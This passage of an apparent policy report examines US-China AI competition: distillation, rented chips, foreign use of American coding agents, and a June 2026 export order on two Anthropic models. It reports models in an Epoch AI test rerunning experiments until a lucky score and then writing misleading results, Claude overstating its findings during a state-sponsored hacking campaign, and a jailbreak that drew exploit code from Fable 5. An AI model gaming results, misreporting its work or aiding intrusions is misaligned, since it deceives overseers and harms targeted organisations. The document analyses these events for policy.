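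If the time between releases depends mainly on compute, a doubling of that time implies that chips abroad supply about half of Moonshot's compute. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia chips abroad were decisive for Kimi K3, which is consistent with this estimate.

This evidence is limited, since it all comes from unnamed Reuters sources at or near two companies. An employee on a late project may prefer to blame Washington, and a company that wants more chips from Beijing has reason to describe its losses as severe. Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment.

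GLM-5.5 missed its November date when the chip rule was only a few days old, and data centres that already had Chinese customers could keep serving them until February 2027, so the rule can't have caused much of that delay. One source attributes the delay partly to distillation safeguards. Moonshot's twelve-month figure is a forecast about losing all of its overseas chips, whereas the rule doesn't restrict small rentals and allows licences for large ones.

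GLM-5.5 may also be late because of its size, since projects that grow this much often are. It has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as the 750-billion-parameter model on which Z.AI built its previous releases. If the share of parameters active for each token stayed the same, training it on the same amount of text would take four times the compute.

Meanwhile, Z.AI kept releasing models, including GLM-5.4 on 23 November. It built GLM-5.4 on the existing 750-billion-parameter model and said that a new design let the model match others with two to three trillion parameters. If that is even roughly true, the safeguards haven't stopped Z.AI from improving its models. But it made this improvement by reusing a base model it already had, as one would expect from a developer short of compute.

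Kimi K3.1 Pro is a similar case. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) describes two months in which Chinese companies released mostly small, fast models while American companies released one flagship after another. This lull followed the tougher safeguards, and many people took it as proof that Chinese models had depended on distillation. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's current index, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and three points below Claude Opus 5.5. 佘 treats this as a clear counter-example to the idea that Chinese models owe everything to copying.

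It does refute the extreme version of that idea. But training takes months, and Anthropic had linked 23 million exchanges to Moonshot between May and July. K3.1 Pro may well have learned from answers Moonshot collected before the safeguards improved, so Kimi K4 will be a better test.

Together, the autumn reports are decent evidence that bought answers are useful, because Moonshot looked for new teacher models when it lost the old ones, but they give little indication of how useful.

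### Other ways to catch up

A rough calculation shows how much there is to explain. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. They also report that yearly additions to the world's AI compute are growing about 2.5-fold a year. Suppose that the quality of a country's models depended only on its compute, and that compute everywhere grew at this rate. On the Federal Reserve's figures, China would be behind by

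log(74 ÷ 14) ÷ log(2.5) ≈ 1.8 years

or about 22 months. The other pair of figures gives 26. The measured gap is three to seven.

National totals are a crude guide, since several American companies split the American share and use much of it to serve customers. The totals also count chips by location, so chips that Moonshot rents in Malaysia don't count as Chinese. Still, something closes most of the gap, and distillation could account for much of that. Epoch AI guessed that distillation cuts the compute needed for similar ability several-fold. A threefold saving would reduce the expected lag to between 7 and 12 months, but so would a threefold saving from any other source, or three times as many chips, so the lag alone can't show how much distillation contributed.

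Moonshot attributes K3's gains to its own research on architecture and training methods, including a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training), a way for the model to look back over earlier text with less computation, and a design that uses only a small part of the network for each token. A developer can't get any of these just by collecting another model's answers. But a list of inventions doesn't show how much each one contributed, and Moonshot has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation.

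Amazon faces no American limits on how many advanced chips it can use at home, yet its Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind the frontier in December, nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's K3.1 Pro. This suggests that having plenty of chips is not enough to keep a model near the frontier. The comparison is loose, because Amazon may put less effort into a model it gives away than Moonshot puts into its main product.

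More efficient training overlaps with research, but later developers get some of the gains without doing the research themselves, because methods spread through papers, open weights and people who change jobs. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, notes that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than for any other transformative technology in history. That is the price of using models, not training them, but it suggests how much cheaper it becomes to match a level that others reached months ago.

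Some Chinese developers may also be training on chips smuggled into China. A senior US official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, according to Just Security, and IAPS repeats a report that DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells in China. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. At the price Indosat paid, $3 billion would buy about 69,000 Blackwells, enough for five simultaneous three-month training runs of 10^26 operations each, though the chips are surely spread over many buyers. SemiAnalysis estimates that there are 750,000 or more restricted Nvidia chips in China, which is more than any known rental business has, so smuggling may matter more than renting for some developers. The H200 chips that Washington has been willing to license since January 2026 could add to the total.

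It is hard to separate the effects of rented chips and distillation in the case of Kimi K3. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Moonshot both of distilling Claude Fable and of having access to Nvidia's GB300, an export-controlled Blackwell system. Yu (2026), in *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*, describes K3 as approaching the leading American systems despite Moonshot's comparatively limited computing resources. If Moonshot regularly used GB300s, its resources were less limited than they looked. Renting them abroad would probably have been legal at the time.

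Chinese-made chips can explain little of how far Z.AI has narrowed the gap so far, because the company has switched on only part of its own data centre, which runs on them. They will matter more if Z.AI trained GLM-5.5 at that data centre and the model turns out well.

### Telling the explanations apart

Training a leading model twice, once with answers bought from another model and once without, is too expensive, but a cheaper comparison between Moonshot and Z.AI will become possible during 2027. Anthropic has accused both companies of distillation, but Moonshot depends much more on rented chips.

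| Main reason for the small gap | What should happen to Moonshot | What should happen to Z.AI |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Slows sharply once large rentals need licences | Slows much less |
| Distillation | Slows while the best teachers are closed to it | Slows about as much |
| Research and efficient training | Keeps roughly its old pace | Keeps roughly its old pace |

If both companies keep their pace, smuggled or Chinese chips could also explain it, so someone would still have to find out what hardware they used. Researchers should judge pace by each company's own scores on a fixed scale, since the lag behind American companies could shrink just because those companies had released less.

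Even then, the effects of policy would be hard to measure. Access to rented chips and distillation narrowed at almost the same time, Moonshot has already found other models to distil, and the US government may license some of the chip rentals. With only two companies, one failed training run could also be mistaken for the effect of a policy.

Comparing abilities within one model could partly separate the effects of distillation from those of a chip shortage. Providers now hide their models' reasoning but still have to deliver finished programs. If distillation is important, a Chinese model's progress should therefore slow first in subjects such as hard mathematics, where a student model learns from the reasoning, and hold up better in ordinary programming. If a chip shortage is the constraint, there is less reason to expect that pattern. The Decoder's argument about Kimi K3 is such a comparison,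 but it covers only one subject, and GLM-5.3 weakened it within a few months.

A developer outside China could measure how much research contributed by training a model with Moonshot's methods, a known amount of compute and no answers bought from other models. Moonshot has published K3's weights, which reveal much of its design.

### Replacing compute or stretching it

A rented chip in Johor does much the same work as one in Shenzhen, so renting is a direct substitute for chips that a Chinese company can't import.

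Distillation mostly makes scarce compute go further rather than replacing it. The best evidence is Moonshot, which had access to tens of millions of Claude's answers and still needed Nvidia chips abroad to build K3. It expects to take at least twice as long between models without those chips. It is now looking for both new chips and new models to distill from.

The gains from rented chips and distillation multiply each other. If distillation cuts the compute a developer needs to a third, 10,000 chips do the work of 30,000. Taking away half the chips leaves the equivalent of 15,000, and so does halving the saving from distillation. Doing both leaves 7,500, a quarter of the original 30,000. The real saving surely varies, and it probably shrinks as a student model approaches its teacher's level, because there is less left to learn from the teacher.

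## Foreign use of US models as skilled labour

Moonshot and Z.AI used American chips and answers from American models to build their own models, but most foreign customers of American models only want to use them for work. Tests that compare Chinese and American models mostly don't measure this use, although it can greatly increase how much a foreign company or government gets done. It may also weaken controls on people, because stopping an engineer from working for a foreign rival achieves less if the rival can pay for a model that does similar work.

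### The espionage campaign of 2025

The best-documented case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. A group was using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to break into organisations' computers. (An agent is a model that carries out a job in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.) Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

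Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and stepped in at a few points, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. Anthropic reports that in one part of the work, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In another, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. People therefore supplied about 3 to 5% of the working time in these two parts, and one operator could in principle have supervised about twenty such jobs at once.

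The real saving in labour was probably smaller. Claude often overstated what it had found, reporting login details that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. The attacks succeeded against only a handful of the 30 targets, and Anthropic doesn't estimate what the group would have managed without Claude. Its report names no victims and gives no technical evidence that would let outsiders check who was responsible.

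The group seems to have gained labour more than expertise from AI. It used mostly standard open-source tools, and independent analysts cited by Woodward and Rogoyski thought the work was new in its organisation and scale.

This kind of labour is cheap and improving quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski report tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which, over eighteen months, the best public models went from making almost no progress in a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. No public model had finished that attack by March 2026, but by July the strongest American models could finish a different simulated attack more often than not. The centre also found that the models' activity tended to be fairly easy to detect.

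Customers with few experts may gain even more. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) describes one in Mali, where a single consultant to the national security authorities used Claude to build a surveillance system. CyberScoop mentions a group of Chinese undergraduates producing software exploits, and reads Anthropic's report as evidence that state hackers have lost their advantage in skill over lone criminals. That conclusion goes a little far, since Anthropic picked the most notable cases and warns that they aren't typical.

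Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in that report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. Restricting only the newest models, as the US order of June 2026 did, would have prevented very little of this misuse.

### What the provider could see

Anthropic could follow the 2025 campaign because Claude's part of the work ran on the company's own service. Anthropic could see which organisations the group was attacking, how fast the work was going and where people had intervened. Over the next ten days it closed accounts as it found them, warned affected organisations where appropriate and gave information to the authorities. A chip seller can do none of this. If the group had bought processors and run an open-weight model on them, Nvidia would have seen no requests and had no account to close.

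But a provider has to recognise misuse before it can stop it. The operators passed the work off as legitimate security testing, and Anthropic noticed only after the campaign was under way. Closing the accounts didn't undo the damage, because the group still had the data it had taken. Anthropic also found signs that the group had handed its access to victims' networks to other teams.

Anthropic also sees only what people do with Claude. A banned group can switch to another company's model or run an open-weight one on its own machines, where no provider can see what it does. The strongest closed models are still much better at network attacks than open-weight ones such as Kimi K3, so a serious attacker has a reason to use them even though this exposes the work to an American company. That reason will weaken as open-weight models improve.

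In Farrell and Newman's terms, the panopticon here belonged to Anthropic, and US officials depended on what the company chose to pass on.

### Chinese companies and American coding agents

Besides visas and the deemed export rules, the United States has since October 2022 limited the work Americans may do for advanced chip factories in China, even Americans who live there. These controls probably do not apply when a company in Shanghai has an American AI model write its software, because the company usually receives no controlled technology and nobody has changed jobs or crossed a border. In 2024 members of Congress proposed the ENFORCE Act, which would have let BIS license exports of some AI systems, according to American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, but that Congress ended without passing it.

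Other Chinese companies besides MiniMax have reportedly used Claude Code. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) cites a July 2026 Financial Times report that Ant Group, a payments company, had unauthorised access to Claude Code. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

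ByteDance makes its own coding agent, Trae. If its engineers used Claude anyway, they presumably found it better for some jobs, though they may also have wanted to study a competitor.

The Chinese government flagged Claude Code as a security risk that same month, so it evidently thought the practice common enough to worry about. *Beyond Claude Code* (Chang, 2026) describes Chinese technology companies rapidly adopting domestic alternatives. *China's coding tools gain as Claude Code is flagged* (Stan, 2026) lists Trae, Alibaba's Qoder, Tencent's CodeBuddy and ZCode from Zhipu (Z.AI). Whether or not the specific warning was justified, a Chinese developer that uses an American coding agent shows an American company part of its work, because the agent has to read the code it works on.

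These reports show that Chinese companies used the tools, but not how much the tools sped up their work. There is much less public evidence about chips. A coding agent can help write design files and testing software, but a chip factory also depends on machine settings and production experience that its owners rarely publish, so a model is unlikely to have learned much of that.

### How much research a customer can buy

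To build an AI model, developers have to write software, decide which experiments to run, and work out what to conclude from the results. They compete hard for people who are good at choosing and interpreting experiments. If a US model can also do this well, foreign customers can rent some of the skill that talent controls are meant to keep in the country.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight AI research problems, in areas such as choosing training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments on a single H100 chip, with 40 hours of chip time per attempt. Twenty-four human experts, some of whom had recently worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, directed the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts tried each problem, and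 their best attempt became the standard for that problem.

Their main measure is a compute multiplier:

multiplier = chip time the expert needed for a score ÷ chip time the model needed for the same score

If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, including the chip, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Most of the difference was the experts' pay.

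This result matters for chip controls as well as talent controls, because a better researcher gets more out of each chip. Jaffe and Sherburn caution that a multiplier of 2 means finishing in half the time on the same hardware, not needing half the hardware. The benefit to a Chinese developer should also be measured against the best model it could use without an American provider, which may itself be quite good. The multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, and the best open-weight model trails by about three months on general tests. If it trails by as much in research, switching to the American model would roughly double what the developer learns from a given amount of chip time, which is a large benefit but smaller than the comparison with human experts suggests.

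Unlike most research problems, each test problem came with a quick, reliable way to score an attempt. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four of the problems, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four problems are too few to make the drop statistically significant, and the experts didn't attempt the harder version. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from a lucky run. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a newly invented component, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. Skilful adaptation therefore seems to have mattered more than invention on these problems.

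*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a method for the later stages of training. Epoch AI compared the results with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method produced 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's produced no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until they got a better score by chance, then wrote up the results misleadingly.

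Newer models didn't match the human method, even though their training data probably included it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, by partly rebuilding the method. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several bad results.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* draws on two more case studies, in which agents did all the engineering for unpublished research questions but the original researchers rejected the answers. All three sources suggest that current models are very good at improving something against a clear measure of success, and much weaker at finding a new idea or judging whether it worked. However, the Epoch AI evidence comes from a single research problem, and the models are improving fast.

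Misleading write-ups reduce what a foreign customer gains. The customer needs someone who can recognise a worthless result, as the operators of the espionage campaign had to recognise login details that didn't work. That takes an expert in AI research, so rented research labour is most useful to organisations that already employ good researchers. Ordinary software is easier to check because a customer can often run it, which may be why one consultant in Mali could do so much.

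### Finished work and know-how

A service can easily export finished work, such as a program or the results of an experiment. But the people who train leading models also know which promising ideas failed, when small experiments give misleading results, and how to keep tens of thousands of chips working together for months. They write down only some of this knowledge, and their employers publish even less of it.

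Claims about what models do inside American companies can mislead if applied to foreign customers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of another model's training from a fairly vague instruction. It also repeats Anthropic's claim that people now make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of work. The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, from November 2026, is more cautious and describes people as still setting priorities and judging which results to pursue. Even if The Decoder's account is right, Sol was working inside OpenAI, presumably with the company's own training software and data, whereas a customer in Hangzhou who rents a similar model has to supply both.

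The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. Engineers learn from reading good code, and they can ask a model to explain it. They might also learn something about the developer's methods from the model, though the developer has good reason to keep those out of a product it sells. But GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had difficulty with a published method, which suggests that a description can be far from a working result.

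Access to American models weakens controls on AI talent mainly for routine engineering and well-defined experiments. A Chinese developer that wants a leading laboratory's methods is still far better off hiring someone who worked there. The Chinese government evidently values such people too, since it has its own controls on AI staff. For the US government, losing such an engineer is also worse than exporting AI labour as a service, because the provider can stop the service.

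### Company rules on who may buy

American companies, not the US government, made most of the rules that keep Chinese customers from using these models. OpenAI never officially offered its services in China, but many developers there used its API anyway. In June 2024 it told them it would start blocking their traffic. Caixin's *OpenAI Enforces Harsher API Restrictions on Unsupported Countries* (2024) gives the start date as 9 July and notes that Iran, North Korea and Russia were also missing from OpenAI's list of supported countries. OpenAI didn't explain the timing. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024), Alibaba and Zhipu posted notices inviting the affected developers to switch to their products.

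A large company can easily satisfy a rule based on the customer's location by opening an account through a subsidiary elsewhere. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2025 that companies from China and other restricted regions were doing this. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore bars any organisation whose ownership makes it subject to control from such a region, wherever it operates, including any that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered there. A Singapore company that is 60% owned by a Beijing company can't use Claude, while one with a 40% Chinese shareholder may be able to.

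Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use Claude for military work or distillation. The rule resembles the US chip controls, which had covered foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies since November 2023. But Anthropic adopted it as a condition of sale, without a statute or a licensing office, and could drop it the same way.

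The rule didn't keep determined users out. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign less than two weeks after announcing the rule, and the reports about Ant and ByteDance came ten months later. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* says the company responded by widening detection and closing more accounts. By October, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026), brokers' trade in access to Claude was growing fast. The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market* cites an occupant of an ordinary office building in Beijing who said six of its roughly 30 tenants were in this business.

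Anthropic has also been checking users' identities since April 2026, sometimes by asking for a government document and a selfie. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* describes uneven results in November. One user who had passed a review on 31 October lost the account after another on 12 November, while others kept theirs after showing Chinese passports. Some of this inconsistency may be hard to avoid, because the rules depend on where people live and who owns a company, while a passport shows citizenship. Many Chinese citizens live in countries where Anthropic sells its services.

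Anthropic had published no totals for identity checks or account closures by then, so outsiders can't tell what share of Chinese use the company stops. The rules probably do more to make access unreliable than to prevent it. Someone who needs a program written this afternoon can buy access from a reseller, but a company that wants thousands of engineers to use Claude has to plan for accounts closing without notice and may have to trust an unknown intermediary with its code.

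That unreliability gives Chinese companies a reason to prefer Trae or Qoder even when Claude is better. Customers who switch permanently stop benefiting from the strongest American models, and the American provider can no longer see what they are doing or cut off their access.

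## The US order of June 2026 on Anthropic's models

American companies mostly decide for themselves which foreigners may use their models, but in June 2026 the US government made that decision for two of Anthropic's models. The Commerce Department sent a letter that cut off every user in the world from a commercial AI service in one evening. The department had never used export controls that way, and it withdrew the order 18 days later.

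### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, with different safeguards. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, which blocked most requests about hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer restrictions, and Anthropic offered it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes the letter's main sentence, which required a licence to export or transfer either model to any destination worldwide or to any "foreign person" anywhere. This covered foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's employees. According to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted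 to foreign military intelligence* (2026), Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

The letter left Americans free to use both models. But according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Its older models stayed available.

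Anthropic's technical staff then met officials almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, and Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes the terms. Mythos 5 could be used by organisations on an attached list, all of which operated or defended critical infrastructure in the United States. Their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use it too. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained unavailable.

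On 30 June the department withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to the American organisations the government had approved. Anthropic was still working with officials to add others, including foreign ones, so the government still had a say in who could use Mythos 5 even after the licence requirement ended.

### The reported reasons

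Lutnick's stated reason was the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get the models. The same evening, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details and that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

According to the best-supported account, the order was prompted by the work of researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. It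 also reports that Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had turned up only minor flaws.

Anthropic later repeated the work with other models. Several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code. On this evidence, attackers could still use other models to get everything that Amazon's researchers had found, despite the order. But Anthropic ran the tests itself, and they do not show what a more determined attacker could have got from Fable 5 with the same method.

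Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. A congresswoman asked him about a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," Kessler replied, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the government had evaluated the risk itself and pointed to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. Anthropic says CAISI has tested both the old and new safeguards and agrees that they are extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, those findings are hard to reconcile with the order, though CAISI may have been more worried about the underlying model.

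Other explanations have much less evidence behind them. According to one report, a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil or reverse-engineer it. This would fit Lutnick's stated reason better than the Amazon jailbreak does. But *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) points out that the report relies on a single source, and Anthropic says officials never raised the issue. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions a claim that Anthropic had given a South Korean telecoms company a powerful version without White House permission, but doesn't say who made it.

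Politics may also have influenced the order. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had blacklisted the company. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Such unequal treatment wouldn't prove a political motive, and within two weeks officials had also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

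An unnamed person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. This claim also warrants caution because of its source.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect at once, without public comment. Kessler said they don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that licence applications usually need.

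Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is § 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. The provision helps the government by expressly allowing an interim control in the form of a notice to one company. But it applies to technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, and Kessler acknowledged that the June order had no interagency review. The department would have to argue that agencies had already identified advanced AI as such a technology.

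The other ground is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. A worldwide requirement is a poor fit for a rule about named countries. The best defence is that a ban on Chinese users alone would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer can log in through a Canadian account. But this argument would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service. Mayer Brown calls the order's reach unprecedented.

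Both grounds also require an export or a transfer, and it is doubtful that either happens when a customer uses a model, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers. BIS had advised companies since 2009 that remote use of computers and software was generally not an export, and that advice was still on its website. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January because lawmakers thought BIS needed new authority over remote access.

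The government's case is weakest for foreigners inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that a deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code. Fable users see only its answers. In a 2016 rule, BIS decided that potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item may not be one either if it doesn't reveal the technology.

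The department could reply that distillation makes access close to a release. Harvard Law Review compares this to object code, which the deemed export rule exempts even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from it. If laborious extraction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why distillation should make an ordinary conversation one. The analogy seems right to me as a matter of law, but distillation has probably transferred far more capability to China than reverse-engineered software ever did, which is a reason for Congress to change the law.

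Anthropic might also have relied on § 734.7 of the EAR, which exempts published software and information. Harvard Law Review calls this plausible, since Fable 5 was on sale worldwide. But it is hard to reconcile with the argument about access, because if customers never receive the model when they use it, Anthropic has not published it by giving them access. The exemption would fit an open-weight model much better.

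Other laws might not have served the government better. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the emergency powers law behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Section 744.6 of the EAR restricts American support for foreign military intelligence, including services as well as exports. It would have been a sounder basis for keeping out military intelligence users, but not for banning every foreigner.

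Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible, but he wrote the day before Bloomberg published the letter. Mayer Brown and Harvard Law Review, writing later, were more doubtful. The government's claim is strongest over the weights, including any release of them to Anthropic's foreign employees, and weak over ordinary use of the models.

No court has clearly settled whether the order was lawful. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada and a platform built on Fable 5, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026), and argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left the court little to vacate, and no ruling seems to have been reported by early December. Anthropic itself obeyed the order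 and negotiated. A company facing criminal penalties has good reason to comply even if it expects to win in court, so the order worked without the government having to prove it was lawful.

### The earlier control on weights

The United States already had a rule controlling exports of AI models, but never enforced it. The January 2025 framework created an export classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have needed a licence to export these weights to any country, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would normally have refused it, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's alert, describes an exception for companies headquartered in allied and partner countries.

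Companies were due to start complying with the framework on 15 May 2025, but BIS decided that month not to enforce it, a decision many accounts describe as a repeal. The classification stayed in the regulations, however, until 19 November 2026, when, as Morrison Foerster notes, the rule on rented chips removed it. The department therefore still had a control on weights in June 2026, but it chose to write a private letter instead.

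| | ECCN 4E091 | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| What it covered | Weights of any closed model above 10^26 operations | Two named models, including use over a network |
| Who needed a licence | Any developer sending weights abroad | Anthropic |
| Treatment of allies | Exception for companies based there | None at first |
| How the government made it | Published rule | Private letter |
| Enforcement | Never | 18 days |

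Enforcing the old control on model weights would not have stopped foreigners from using Fable 5, because they never received its weights. It also could not have treated Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differently, since the two share an underlying model and differ in their safeguards. Such a control is useful mainly against a developer that wants to install its model in a foreign data centre or an employee who tries to take a copy abroad.

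The threshold was based on training compute, which is easy to state in a rule but is an indirect measure of danger. As distillation and better methods cut the compute a developer needs, a fixed threshold would have missed a growing number of capable models. The June order, by contrast, applied to exactly the models that worried officials, but other developers could not tell from it whether their models would be next.

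### When an answer is itself controlled

Even if using a model is not an export, a particular answer might be. The EAR define technology by its content, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's rules for military goods, treat technical data similarly. A working design for a missile guidance system is equally dangerous whether an engineer or a model wrote it, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that authorship makes no difference because the rules depend on content.

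The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote that article, worked with an ITAR expert to test models from four leading American developers. They asked plain questions about several kinds of military equipment, without jailbreaks. Every model gave information that would probably count as controlled in at least one category. The institute has not published the categories, so outsiders can't check the result. It also didn't build anything to test whether the answers were correct. Correctness matters legally because a design that doesn't work is arguably not information needed to make the item.

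Many answers would be exempt from export controls because they repeat public information, but Just Security argues that this exemption won't cover everything. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and the ITAR exempt only information published in certain ways. A private answer to one customer also doesn't count as publication just because anyone could have asked the same question.

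The Just Security article identifies the developer as the exporter, because the developer decides who gets access and what safeguards to use. Under BIS's 2009 opinion, a cloud provider is normally not the exporter of a customer's results, but a customer who rents machines supplies the program and the data. When a customer asks a model for a design, the provider's own system produces the information. This difference supports the article's reading, although neither BIS nor the State Department has issued guidance on it.

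If that reading is correct, developers are in a difficult position. Civil penalties under these rules don't require intent, so a developer could be liable even when a user tricks the model. Deciding whether one piece of information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the restrictions also depend on the recipient's nationality and location. A reply that needs no licence for a Canadian in Canada might need one for a South African in Texas and be forbidden altogether for a Russian in Russia. A model has to answer in seconds, usually without knowing these details. If developers blocked every topic on the control lists, their models couldn't help with a great deal of ordinary engineering.

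Rozenshtein suggests that the June order might rest on this theory, with exploit code as the controlled technology. Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick required a licence for the models rather than for particular answers, and did not identify any controlled item that the answers would help someone make. The EAR also exempt technology shared to disclose or fix software vulnerabilities. This exemption covers much of what Fable 5's users would have wanted from it.

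For future policy, a control on answers has an important advantage over the June order because it could apply only to dangerous requests. Anthropic's safeguards already work roughly this way. To settle the dispute, the company trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time and passes the blocked requests to an older model. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine programming. Just Security recommends a similar approach for the government, with strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest.

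### Fast but indiscriminate

The order worked far faster than a chip control, which can't stop chips already installed. Customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours, even in the middle of a job.

Despite the speed of the cutoff, users kept the three days' worth of answers they had already received. Foreign customers could also switch immediately to Anthropic's older models or to a competitor's. The order denied them only what Fable 5 did better than the next best model, and it was apparently no better at finding the flaws in Amazon's report.

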